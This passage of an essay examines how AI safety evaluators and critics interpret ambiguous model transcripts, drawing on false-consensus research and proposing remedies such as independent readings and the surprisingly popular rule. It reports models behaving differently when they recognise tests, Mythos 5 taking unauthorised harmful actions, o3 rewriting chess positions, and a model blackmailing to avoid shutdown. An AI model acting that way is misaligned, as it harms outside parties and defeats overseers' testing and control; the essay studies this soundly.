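Catastrophes are too rare for that kind of learning. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent per release and another puts it at 2 percent, and their company then makes 20 releases without one. The chance of that record was 98 percent (0.999^20) if the first evaluator is right and 67 percent (0.98^20) if the second is. Although the two estimates differ by a factor of 20, someone who began by thinking them equally likely to be right should now be only 59 percent sure that the first is right, so both evaluators can go on believing that experience supports them.

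AI developers get feedback on common failures faster than participants in a campus experiment do. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* warns that developers may discover some failures only after release, and proposes using real conversations from a recent model to simulate how the next one will behave. Evaluators who predict failure rates this way can check their predictions a few weeks later. They would learn how far to trust their judgment about common failures, though perhaps not about rare ones or ones that a model conceals. Some incidents can take months to be discovered, as the January incident did in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

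Slow feedback should therefore strengthen overconfidence. It matters less for false consensus, because a company can ask its staff what they think at any time. Even prompt feedback may not reduce false consensus much, since Krueger and Clement's students kept projecting their own answers after seeing the actual percentage of people who agreed with each statement.

### Private knowledge

An evaluator usually knows things about a model that outsiders do not. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that labs usually cannot share users' private conversations, so often only the lab that built a model can see the most informative evidence about its behaviour. Staff may also have worked with the model for weeks before its release. This knowledge can justify more confidence than a published report supports.

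Suppose public test results favour a reassuring reading by 2 to 1, and private material that only insiders see favours it by a further 5 to 1. Starting from even odds, an insider should be 91 percent sure of that reading and an outsider 67 percent, so they would disagree by 24 points even though neither has made a mistake.

The insider is wrong to expect the outsider to be 91 percent sure too, or to decide that his doubts show carelessness. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) reports this sort of error. The researchers told some participants what several companies had actually earned, then asked them to predict the forecasts of people who did not know. The informed participants' predictions leaned toward the actual earnings. Trading in a market reduced the bias by about half.

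Private knowledge should therefore justify more of an evaluator's confidence, but also lead her to overestimate how much outsiders will agree with her. It is hard for her to correct this by explaining herself, because she may be unable to convey in a few pages an impression formed over months of daily use.

### Colleagues who think alike

The 1977 studies asked students about their fellow students, who weren't hired to work together. An AI company selects its evaluators for similar skills, and many of them probably share an outlook on AI before they join.

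In *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, Robbins and Krueger (2005) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that people project their own views more strongly onto groups they belong to than onto other groups. *They cooperate with us* (2008) calls it a common finding that people do not project significantly onto outsiders. But Robbins and Krueger also found stronger projection in groups that researchers had created for an experiment than in existing social categories, so the laboratory results may overstate projection among real colleagues.

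An evaluator will probably expect her team to read the evidence much as she does, and expect this less of outside critics. Projecting her view onto the team is often justified, as Hoch's results suggested, but 20 colleagues who think alike may still provide only about as much evidence as two independent opinions.

What a developer assumes about outsiders depends largely on whom she counts as one of her own. She may assume that a former colleague who now works for an external review group will agree with her, and be surprised when he does not. She may also assume that a hostile columnist disagrees with her about everything. Robinson and colleagues found this second error among political opponents, who exaggerated how far apart their views were. With declared critics, the difference in setting may therefore replace false consensus with its opposite, an overestimate of disagreement.

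### Interpreting evidence in meetings

Students in the original studies answered alone, whereas evaluators at an AI company discuss their interpretations of the evidence. This should reduce false consensus, because people who have heard each other's opinions don't have to guess them. How much it helps depends on who speaks and what they mention.

Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes*, Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) had French secondary-school students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they mostly liked, and Americans, about whom they had reservations. Afterwards, they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. This happens partly because when most members lean one way, most of the arguments they hear favour that side. A team that mildly suspects a model was confused,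 or that it was deceptive, could therefore leave a meeting convinced of its initial view.

In *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality* (1995), Heath and Gonzalez found that people became surer of their judgments after interacting with others, although the judgments were no better. Of the group findings, this is the closest to the situation in a release decision.

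Groups also neglect information that only one member has. Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, 83 percent of groups chose the one with the most strengths. When each member had read about only some of that candidate's strengths, so that the group had to combine what its members knew, fewer than a quarter chose him.

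A team is likely to discuss the table of scores that everyone has seen, and may never hear about the odd transcript that only one person read. Probability explains part of this. If each of six evaluators independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all six has an 88 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^6), compared with 30 percent for a fact known to only one.

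Discussion does not always produce agreement. The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed no more often overall after their discussions. They had to explain why they disagreed, which many meetings do not require. On balance, meetings should weaken false consensus among people who speak up and strengthen confidence in the team's initial interpretation.

### Pay, deadlines and competition

The students in the campus experiment had no financial reason to prefer one answer over another. At an AI company, an alarming interpretation of safety evidence may delay a product, disappoint colleagues and let a rival release first. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, wrote in 2024 that evaluations must be especially trustworthy when a decision not to deploy would cost a company a lot of money. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Apollo added that current evaluations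 could not yet hold up in a court dispute over such a decision.

In experiments on loyalty, forensic experts who had one short meeting and received a modest fee shifted their scores toward the side they thought had hired them, which suggests that these pressures can influence honest people. An evaluator at an AI company has much stronger ties to her employer, but she also has reasons to be cautious about release. She may have joined the company because she was worried about AI, and her reputation will suffer if a model she approved does serious harm.

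Incentives should make staff more confident in reassuring readings of the evidence. Deadlines probably make them more confident in any reading, because an evaluator with an hour left is unlikely to look for a second interpretation. Competition could help in one way, because everyone at an AI company knows that critics will accuse it of a conflict of interest, and this may prompt some evaluators to question themselves. But research on the bias blind spot suggests they will more often question their colleagues.

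### When the model may recognise a test

An AI model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a supermarket manager in a written story cannot do. Evaluators then have to interpret behaviour that the test itself may have influenced.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 attempted a harmful, unauthorised action against an outside party in 60 percent of runs, while the later Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and such mentions were much more common in newer Anthropic models. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from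 models recognising the test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside AISI's findings. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about why newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. These positions are compatible. Each organisation stressed the explanation one might expect from it, but neither treated that explanation as plain fact, which a thorough naive realist would have done.

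Counting only what models write can also understate how often they suspect they are being tested. In April 2026, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that researchers who examined Mythos Preview's internals found signs of this suspicion in about 29 percent of transcripts where the model had written nothing about it.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, although many people assume that a model that recognises a test will behave better in it. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted performance in opposite directions. An evaluator who knows that a model suspected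 a test therefore still has to work out what it thought the testers wanted.

Gilovich found that false consensus grows with room for interpretation, so this ambiguity should strengthen the effect. Publicity about models recognising tests may weaken it, because evaluators now have a reason to doubt their first reading. The effect should be strongest where the ambiguity is less familiar, such as when two evaluators assume different things about what the model took the test to be.

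### AI models as graders

Developers produce far more transcripts than people can read, so AI models now grade many of them. When Anthropic searched for security incidents in 2026, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. In one section of Anthropic's August risk report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models. Outside testers also rely on developers' models. AISI, for example, used Claude Opus 5 to run its simulated scenarios.

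Language models have shown something like a false consensus effect themselves. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave the four stories from the 1977 study to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, and had each model play 40 different students. The models' choices were too uniform for the researchers to compare models that chose differently. GPT-4, for example, decided to write the term paper alone all 40 times. So they told each model which option it had chosen and asked how many people would agree. Each model showed a significant effect in three of the four stories, though it was generally smaller than in humans.

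Assigning the choices makes this result harder to interpret, because a model told "you chose to sign" may reasonably take this as a hint about what people usually do. All four models are also long out of date, and the study provides little evidence about how a 2026 model would grade a transcript.

More recent research deals with a related problem, in which AI graders favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that graded medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than a panel of other models did. Graders also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. Their bias was slightly smaller when they could see which model had written each answer than when the names were hidden.

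*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured their own answers even when they had to grade against a list of specific criteria. The bias was larger when a grader recognised an answer as its own, which it can apparently do from the text alone. On two of the benchmarks, the bias also grew with the length of the answer, perhaps because long answers are harder to judge. This is worrying for safety tests because transcripts of AI agents can be extremely long, although neither study was about safety tests.

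*Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that a grader may prefer answers from its own model family because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* largely deals with this objection by comparing the grader's ranking of an answer with other models' rankings of the same answer. But favouring one's own output is different from false consensus, which concerns estimates of how many others would agree. A company could test for false consensus by asking a grader for its verdict and the percentage of human experts it expects to agree, then asking the experts.

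Automated grading probably strengthens overconfidence among the staff who rely on it. An evaluator who reads a transcript has a chance to notice a second interpretation. A model's one-line summary, such as "the agent became confused", is already an interpretation, but she may take it for an observation. Running the same grader ten times may not help, because each run is likely to make the same mistake.

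### Rival explanations of the same overconfidence

If AI developers turn out to be surer of their safety conclusions than the evidence warrants, naive realism is only one possible reason. Commercial motive, confirmation bias, plain error and justified private knowledge could each produce a similarly confident report. They can also occur together, so a test would aim to find out how much each contributes.

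A company could test for commercial motive by changing the name on a transcript. All the evaluators would read the same behaviour, but half would be told that their own company's model produced it and half that a rival's did. If money or loyalty drives their certainty, they should be surer of reassuring readings when they think the model is their own. Naive realism predicts that they will be too sure in both cases, and equally overconfident whether they interpret the behaviour as deception or confusion.

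Some published evidence counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that a company only wants to reassure people. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed further examples of worrying behaviour by its own models. It also said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). But candour can also earn trust or help a company prepare for regulation, and publishing bad news does not show how objectively its staff read ambiguous results.

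Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs and to interpret new evidence in their favour. Lee Ross also helped to document this bias in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), for which he, Lord and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one supporting each side. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and reported that their views had become stronger.

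Unlike naive realism, confirmation bias requires a prior belief. Researchers could therefore give evaluators all the evidence about an unfamiliar model at once, before they had formed any opinion of it. If the evaluators were still too sure of their first reading and expected nearly everyone to share it, confirmation bias would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also show them a plausible alternative reading. Evaluators who had never thought of it should become less sure, while those defending a belief will look for a flaw in it. Participants did become less sure when Griffin, Dunning and Ross had them imagine several versions of a situation.

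Plain error is a simpler explanation than naive realism, since it assumes only that people working quickly make mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant risks at that level of capability, but it considered the standard of rigour too low for more capable models. A second team could separate error from naive realism by repeating the whole analysis from the raw transcripts. If the first team's overconfidence came from a bug or a missed file, it should disappear once someone points this out. If two careful teams with correct data reach different conclusions, and each is very sure and expects the other to agree, error is not the main problem.

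It is harder at an AI company than in a campus experiment to rule out that people are right to be confident, because the evidence that would justify their confidence is private. One test is to show that evidence to outside reviewers. If they become as confident as the company, private knowledge explains why they were less confident before. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report gives this explanation only a little support, since METR did not find Anthropic's private material sufficient. Another test is to ask the company's staff to predict how confident reviewers will be after reading only the public report. Staff who understand that their own confidence rests on private knowledge should predict considerable doubt, while naive realists should predict less doubt than the reviewers report.

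### The critics' own readings

Outside critics and researchers who warn about AI risk interpret the same kinds of transcripts, and naive realism also applies to them. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI argue in detail that some research on scheming reads too much into what models do. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

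When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took it as a new phrase without working out how often such a combination would appear by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted his own chimpanzee's signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without knowing it. The researchers had sincerely credited the ape with what they had contributed themselves.

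Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming often rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerate their results. One of their examples is a study of models that cheated at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that a model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when such a move might equally be a bad one. The chess researchers had assumed an intention, much as an evaluator does when she decides that a model deleted its draft to deceive her.

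Summerfield and colleagues also suggest why researchers might do this. Most people in AI safety are worried about AI, and a small, close-knit group with overlapping authors wrote much of the research, which creates a risk of motivated reasoning and groupthink. This is plausible, but Summerfield and colleagues did not measure either. Naive realism also predicts that critics will attribute an opponent's reading to bias, whether or not the attribution is right.

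Researchers who study scheming accepted some of the criticism and rejected the rest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer he felt Summerfield and colleagues had lumped his work in with weaker studies, although they had praised his 2024 paper for its strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail, said the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading would suggest. He wished machine learning researchers had more training in experimental design, but thought such a fast-moving field would still need quick, less rigorous work too.

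In the blackmail study, the two sides agree about what happened but interpret it differently. In a fictional scenario, a model learned that the man planning to shut it down was having an affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that the team had closed off the model's other options one by one until blackmail was the best way to reach its goal. Critics think this shows that the researchers steered the model into blackmail. Lynch replied that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had prominently stated that the scenario did not represent normal use. Demonstrations like this can prove that a failure is possible, but they cannot show how common it is, and readers may easily mistake one claim for the other.

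The dispute over language is harder to settle with better experiments. Summerfield and colleagues object to phrases such as models that "understand that they are scheming", because a model can play many roles, as an actor can. But deception is difficult to define without mentioning what one party wants another to believe, so anyone who tests for it needs some language of this kind. The practical question is whether researchers have ruled out simpler explanations before using such language.

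Not all researchers in the field see scheming everywhere. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that because current models do not really pursue coherent goals across different situations, his team studies covert actions as a simpler substitute. Events since 2025 have weakened one of the critics' objections, that models misbehave mainly in contrived stories. In nine of 43 runs of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The model may have been pursuing its assigned task too aggressively rather than scheming, but nobody had written a story to elicit the behaviour.

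Readers interpreted the critique in different ways. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited it as evidence that researchers design such tests to grab headlines, although Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted stricter methods because they take the risks seriously. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, harrymayne1 writes that some researchers thought the paper summed up problems they had seen for years, while others said privately that it missed the point. harrymayne1 considers the recommendations relatively uncontroversial and suspects that people mainly disagree about how many studies the criticisms fit. If so, the two camps may be closer than they think, as liberals and conservatives were in their readings of the Howard Beach case.

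## Methods tested for correcting overconfident readings

Developers and their critics can both be too sure of what a transcript means, so an effective remedy should help either side. Psychologists have tested several, though apparently never on people who evaluate AI models. The best-supported methods have people work through a specific alternative interpretation or collect their judgments separately. A general reminder to be objective helps less. The evidence for the reviews and reporting rules that AI developers have adopted is mostly indirect.

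### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two ways to reduce bias. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and led others to consider the opposite of what they believed. One experiment was on how people interpret new evidence about social issues, and the other was on how they test their first impression of someone's personality.

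In both experiments, prompting participants to consider the opposite corrected more of the bias than appealing to fairness did. The researchers prompted them with either an explicit instruction or materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that this worked better because it gave participants a specific task, while people who already feel objective will think they are already following an instruction to be fair.

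An evaluator who suspects deception could imagine that the model made the same remark about exercises but then kept its good draft instead of deleting it. If she would no longer read the remark as a sign of test awareness, she is inferring awareness from the deletion and shouldn't count the remark as separate evidence.

The method should also make an evaluator less sure when she has overlooked how well the other reading fits. Suppose a reassured evaluator starts with even odds that the model is confused or deceptive. She thinks a confused model would produce a transcript like this one 38 percent of the time and a deceptive model only 2 percent of the time, so the odds of confusion are 19 to 1 and she is 95 percent sure. If she works through what a deceptive model would write and raises the 2 percent to 16, the odds fall to about 2.4 to 1 and her confidence to 70 percent. She has learned nothing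 new about the model, but she has corrected an estimate to which she had given too little thought.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that considering the opposite also works on experts in a real-world setting. They studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, so listing arguments seems to offset the anchor's effect rather than prevent it. At an AI company, the verdict on the previous model could anchor the verdict on the next one.

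This evidence is limited because Lord and colleagues had only about 150 participants, who judged social issues and personalities rather than technical records. The method also depends on thinking of the right alternative. An evaluator who weighs confusion against deception may never consider that the test software failed. And since imagining a possibility can make it seem more likely, an evaluator might abandon a sound reading. Griffin, Dunning and Ross had people imagine several versions of a situation, which may be safer than imagining a single opposite.

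### Teaching people about naive realism

A company could instead teach its staff about naive realism and hope that they recognise it in themselves. Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues tested this approach in *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts* (2014), which reports three experiments on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, two with Jewish citizens of Israel and one with Palestinian citizens. Participants read either a description of naive realism or a neutral text, chosen at random (Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin, *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?*). The description did not mention the conflict or the other side, and it presented naive realism as what other psychologists call the bias blind spot.

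Participants with hawkish views reported more openness to the other side's account of the conflict if they had read about naive realism, but those with dovish views did not. In the third experiment, hawkish participants started out more attached to their own side's account and more resistant to the other side's. They were also better than dovish participants at recognising the bias in themselves after reading about it, and Nasie and colleagues suggest that this is why only hawkish participants changed. Dovish participants may also have had less room to change, because they were more open to begin with.

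The experiments measured how open people said they were, and people who have just read about closed-mindedness may guess which answer the researchers hope for. An evaluator who becomes more willing to listen to a critic also doesn't necessarily get better at telling confusion from deception. This training might be most useful before a meeting between two teams that have stopped listening to each other.

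Warning people about a bias is less promising as a way to correct their numerical estimates. Krueger and Clement's warning to students had no reliable effect, perhaps because knowing about a bias does not tell people how far to adjust.

### Answering to someone else

People who expect to explain a judgment to others sometimes think harder about it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this improves judgment, makes no difference or makes it worse. In an interview published by Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), Philip Tetlock said accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, do not know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. In his view, most other kinds of accountability do not improve judgment.

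Someone who knows what her audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. Tetlock said that people sometimes do this without noticing, and that some return to their old opinion when the audience has gone. Someone who has already committed to a view tends to look for reasons she was right, which makes her view more extreme and rigid. Someone who doesn't know her audience's view and hasn't committed to one of her own has to anticipate a reasonable critic's objections. According to a passage Beck quotes from the review, an audience that seems illegitimate can also backfire, because people may assert their views more strongly or stop trying.

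Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which holding people accountable brought their stated probabilities closer to how often they were right and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. But they also cite experiments in which accountability made people more defensive, more committed to a failing course of action, or more easily distracted by information of little value.

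Professionals outside the laboratory may respond differently again. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy among account, research and creative staff from several agencies. It reports that accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was socially acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. An evaluator who presents her reading to an executive whose planned release date she knows is in a similar position. She would come closer to Tetlock's conditions if she had not yet told anyone her verdict and expected to explain it to a respected reviewer whose opinion she did not know.

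A company must also decide whether people should answer for their methods (process accountability) or for whether their forecasts come true (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice for intelligence analysts. Under a 2007 directive that emphasised methods, analysts at American intelligence agencies were to express their uncertainty properly, separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions, and include alternative analyses where appropriate. An AI developer could adopt all three practices for system cards, and separating evidence from assumptions would address the tendency to leave out interpretive steps that seem obvious.

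People held accountable for their process may learn to display rigour rather than practise it. Outcome accountability avoids this problem, but people can game it in other ways. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, they changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to make reported profits rise. Evaluators whose pay depended on accurate forecasts might similarly prefer easy questions. Catastrophes are too rare for forecasts about them to be scored, so a developer has to rely mainly on process accountability for the judgments that matter most.

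### Asking for an answer and a forecast

The false consensus effect can help a group find the right answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people to answer a question and to predict how others would answer. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people give than the group predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they realised that many others did not know about Harrisburg. The average forecast for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual share of yes votes, so "no" was surprisingly popular. Confidence would not have revealed the right answer, because both groups were about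 equally sure.

The rule would apply to a panel of evaluators as follows. Suppose that 12 evaluators read a transcript on their own.

| Evaluator's reading | Number of evaluators | Forecast share for "harmless" | Forecast share for "warning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| Warning | 4 | 55% | 45% |
| Whole panel (average forecast) | 12 | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| Actual share of the panel | | 66.7% | 33.3% |

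Eight of the 12 panelists chose "harmless" and forecast, on average, that 80 percent of the panel would choose it. The four who chose "warning" forecast 55 percent for "harmless", so the false consensus gap is 25 points. The whole panel's average forecast for "harmless" is (8 × 80 + 4 × 55)/12, or 71.7 percent, but only 66.7 percent chose it. "Warning" received 33.3 percent of the votes against a forecast of 28.3 percent. A majority vote would call the transcript harmless, but the surprisingly popular answer, the one chosen more often than forecast, is "warning".

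The 12 evaluators could all have reasoned soundly. Under the Beta formula, a prior worth three observations produces a 25-point gap between the two forecasts, and evaluators would arrive at exactly these forecasts if they started out expecting 73 percent of colleagues to say "harmless".

A model with two possible situations shows why the minority could be right. Suppose all the evaluators think at the start that the transcript is equally likely to be harmless or a warning. They also know that 95 percent of people in their job would call such a transcript harmless if it were harmless, and 51 percent would if it were a warning. Someone who reads the transcript as harmless should then predict that about 80 percent will call it harmless, and someone who reads it as a warning should predict about 55 percent. The actual share was 66.7 percent, which is closer to 51 than to 95. If the 12 readings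 are independent, this result is roughly 60 times as likely when the transcript is a warning as when it is harmless.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 22.2 percent fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though that difference was not statistically significant. Compared with a majority vote, the reduction in errors ranged from 48 percent on state capitals to 14 percent on general knowledge.

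The experiments with professionals are more relevant to AI companies. Dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant, and the rule matched the correct diagnoses better than the other methods did. Art professionals judged whether works would sell for more than $30,000. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional had allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted the same background knowledge once per person. In the same way, a majority of evaluators could dismiss a real warning because each of them knows that most odd transcripts turn out to be harmless.

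### When the surprisingly popular answer is wrong

The result for the invented panel is fragile. If one of the four evaluators who saw a warning had instead seen a harmless transcript and forecast 80 percent, like the others who saw one, the average forecast would be 73.75 percent and the actual share would be 75 percent, making "harmless" surprisingly popular. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, the rule was almost infallible with large groups and good but imperfect with small ones.

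Shared errors also weaken the vote. If the evaluators' readings have a correlation of 0.5, the 12 evaluators count as fewer than two independent people, and the evidence in the vote shrinks from about 60:1 to about 2:1 by a rough calculation. The rule also cannot recover information that nobody has. If a model left no trace of why it deleted the draft, a panel can at best find the answer that fits the transcript, which may still be wrong.

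Poor forecasts make the rule less effective but not always harmful. People who find forecasting too hard tend to guess near 50 percent, which moves the result toward the majority's answer. This probably limited the gains on general knowledge questions, where 81 percent of the average forecasts fell between 40 and 60 percent. The NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 also gave forecasts near 50 percent. For all six statements from that survey in the earlier table, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

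Forecasts that are wrong for social reasons are more dangerous. Suppose a company's staff wrongly believe that their colleagues are complacent, and forecast that 90 percent will call a transcript harmless. If only 80 percent do, the rule will pick "warning" because the staff misjudged each other's attitudes, even if the transcript is harmless and the minority had no special knowledge. Public disputes can cause such mistakes, as the exaggerated gap between liberals and conservatives in the Howard Beach study suggests. When a result contradicts the majority, developers should therefore reread the transcript rather than accept the result as final.

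People can also manipulate the rule by submitting a dishonestly low forecast for the answer they want to win. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec devised earlier, discourages this by scoring each person's forecast for accuracy and each answer by

log(actual share / forecast share).

On the panel, using simple averages and natural logarithms, "warning" scores 0.16 and "harmless" scores −0.07. Evaluators can expect to score better by answering honestly because their own views influence their forecasts of how others will answer. An evaluator who sees a harmless transcript expects 80 percent to agree, more than the panel's average forecast of 71.7 percent, so she expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common. One who sees a warning expects 45 percent to agree, also more than the average forecast of 28.3 percent. If either lied, she would expect a negative score. The method doesn't require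 knowing the correct answers, so it suits questions about a model's intentions that may never be settled. However, researchers could test the surprisingly popular rule only on questions whose answers they knew.

### Practices that developers could adopt

AI developers and outside reviewers already use several practices that could reduce overconfidence. The evidence that these practices improve judgment is uneven.

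| Practice | Evidence about judgment | Use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Independent readings before discussion | Tested in research on groups and crowds | Reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used it |
| Neutral survey wording | Tested for estimates of consensus | METR recommended changes to Anthropic's survey |
| Stating in advance what would change the conclusion | Apparently untested among AI evaluators | Adopted in part |
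| Publishing dissent | Apparently untested among AI evaluators | Part of Anthropic's rules for external review |
| External review | Indirect, from research on accountability | Required in some circumstances |

Independent readings have the strongest support of the five methods, and the panel method depends on them. According to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, some researchers have found that crowds do worse when their members can communicate, presumably because their errors become correlated. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each team member read the document alone and listed concerns before the group analysed it. Later, two members each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. A developer could do the same with little extra work, and could also hide which company's model produced a transcript, as medical researchers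 hide which treatment a patient received in blinded assessment.

Galesic and colleagues found that wording affects the forecasts, and it affects the readings too. The question should not reveal which answer would delay a release.

Stating in advance what would change a conclusion makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended that it describe what behaviour would invalidate it. One reason was that the case assumes a model lacks some abilities, such as situational awareness, that developers deliberately improve to make models more useful. Under STREAM, a voluntary standard released in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers should report what results would have overturned their conclusions and whether staff disagreed about them. This makes a report easier to check, but it would take an experiment to show that it makes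 the writers better calibrated.

A condition that a developer states in advance can still leave room for interpretation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because the threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

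How Anthropic reads its AI research threshold could affect whether an outside review is compulsory. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one for significantly redacted reports on "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. No current model has done so on a narrow reading, but on a broad reading the company has met the threshold and the requirement applies. The definition alone does not settle which reading is right.

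### Rules for outside review

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2, 2026. The policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, demand a review of all or part of a risk report. Anthropic gave the Trust this power in April, as well as the power to approve the reviewers. Reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead and have no financial interest in Anthropic. Individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff, and the reviewing organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income.

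These conditions address commercial interest better than they address a shared outlook. A reviewer who trained with the company's evaluators and has read the same papers could meet every condition and still share their assumptions. A second reviewer from another field might add more independent evidence than one with the same background.

The timetable also matters, given the research on accountability. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then share it with the board and the Trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. The writers know beforehand that outsiders may read their work, which could prompt them to anticipate objections. But the objections arrive after the executives have committed themselves, and people tend to defend a decision they have committed to instead of reconsidering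 it. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report. Reviewers' comments would be more useful if they also arrived before the executives approved it.

The policy requires reviewers to say whether they disagree with any key claim and why, and whether redactions in the public version are material to the disagreement. They may publish criticism as long as it reveals no confidential information. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and the executives, board and Trust see the internal feedback on it. A yearly outside check covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so Anthropic could pass even if everyone had misread the evidence.

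Outside readings have remained hard to check even when reviewers had extensive access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the reviewers a large amount of private data but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative from the published report. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. That shared uncertainty is the opposite of what naive realism predicts, but readers cannot interpret the redacted evidence for themselves.

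METR published its disagreement about the research threshold on November 5, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing does not show that METR changed the company's mind. According to Zinner, an earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that Anthropic might be about to meet the threshold, and METR's disagreement was about models from July.

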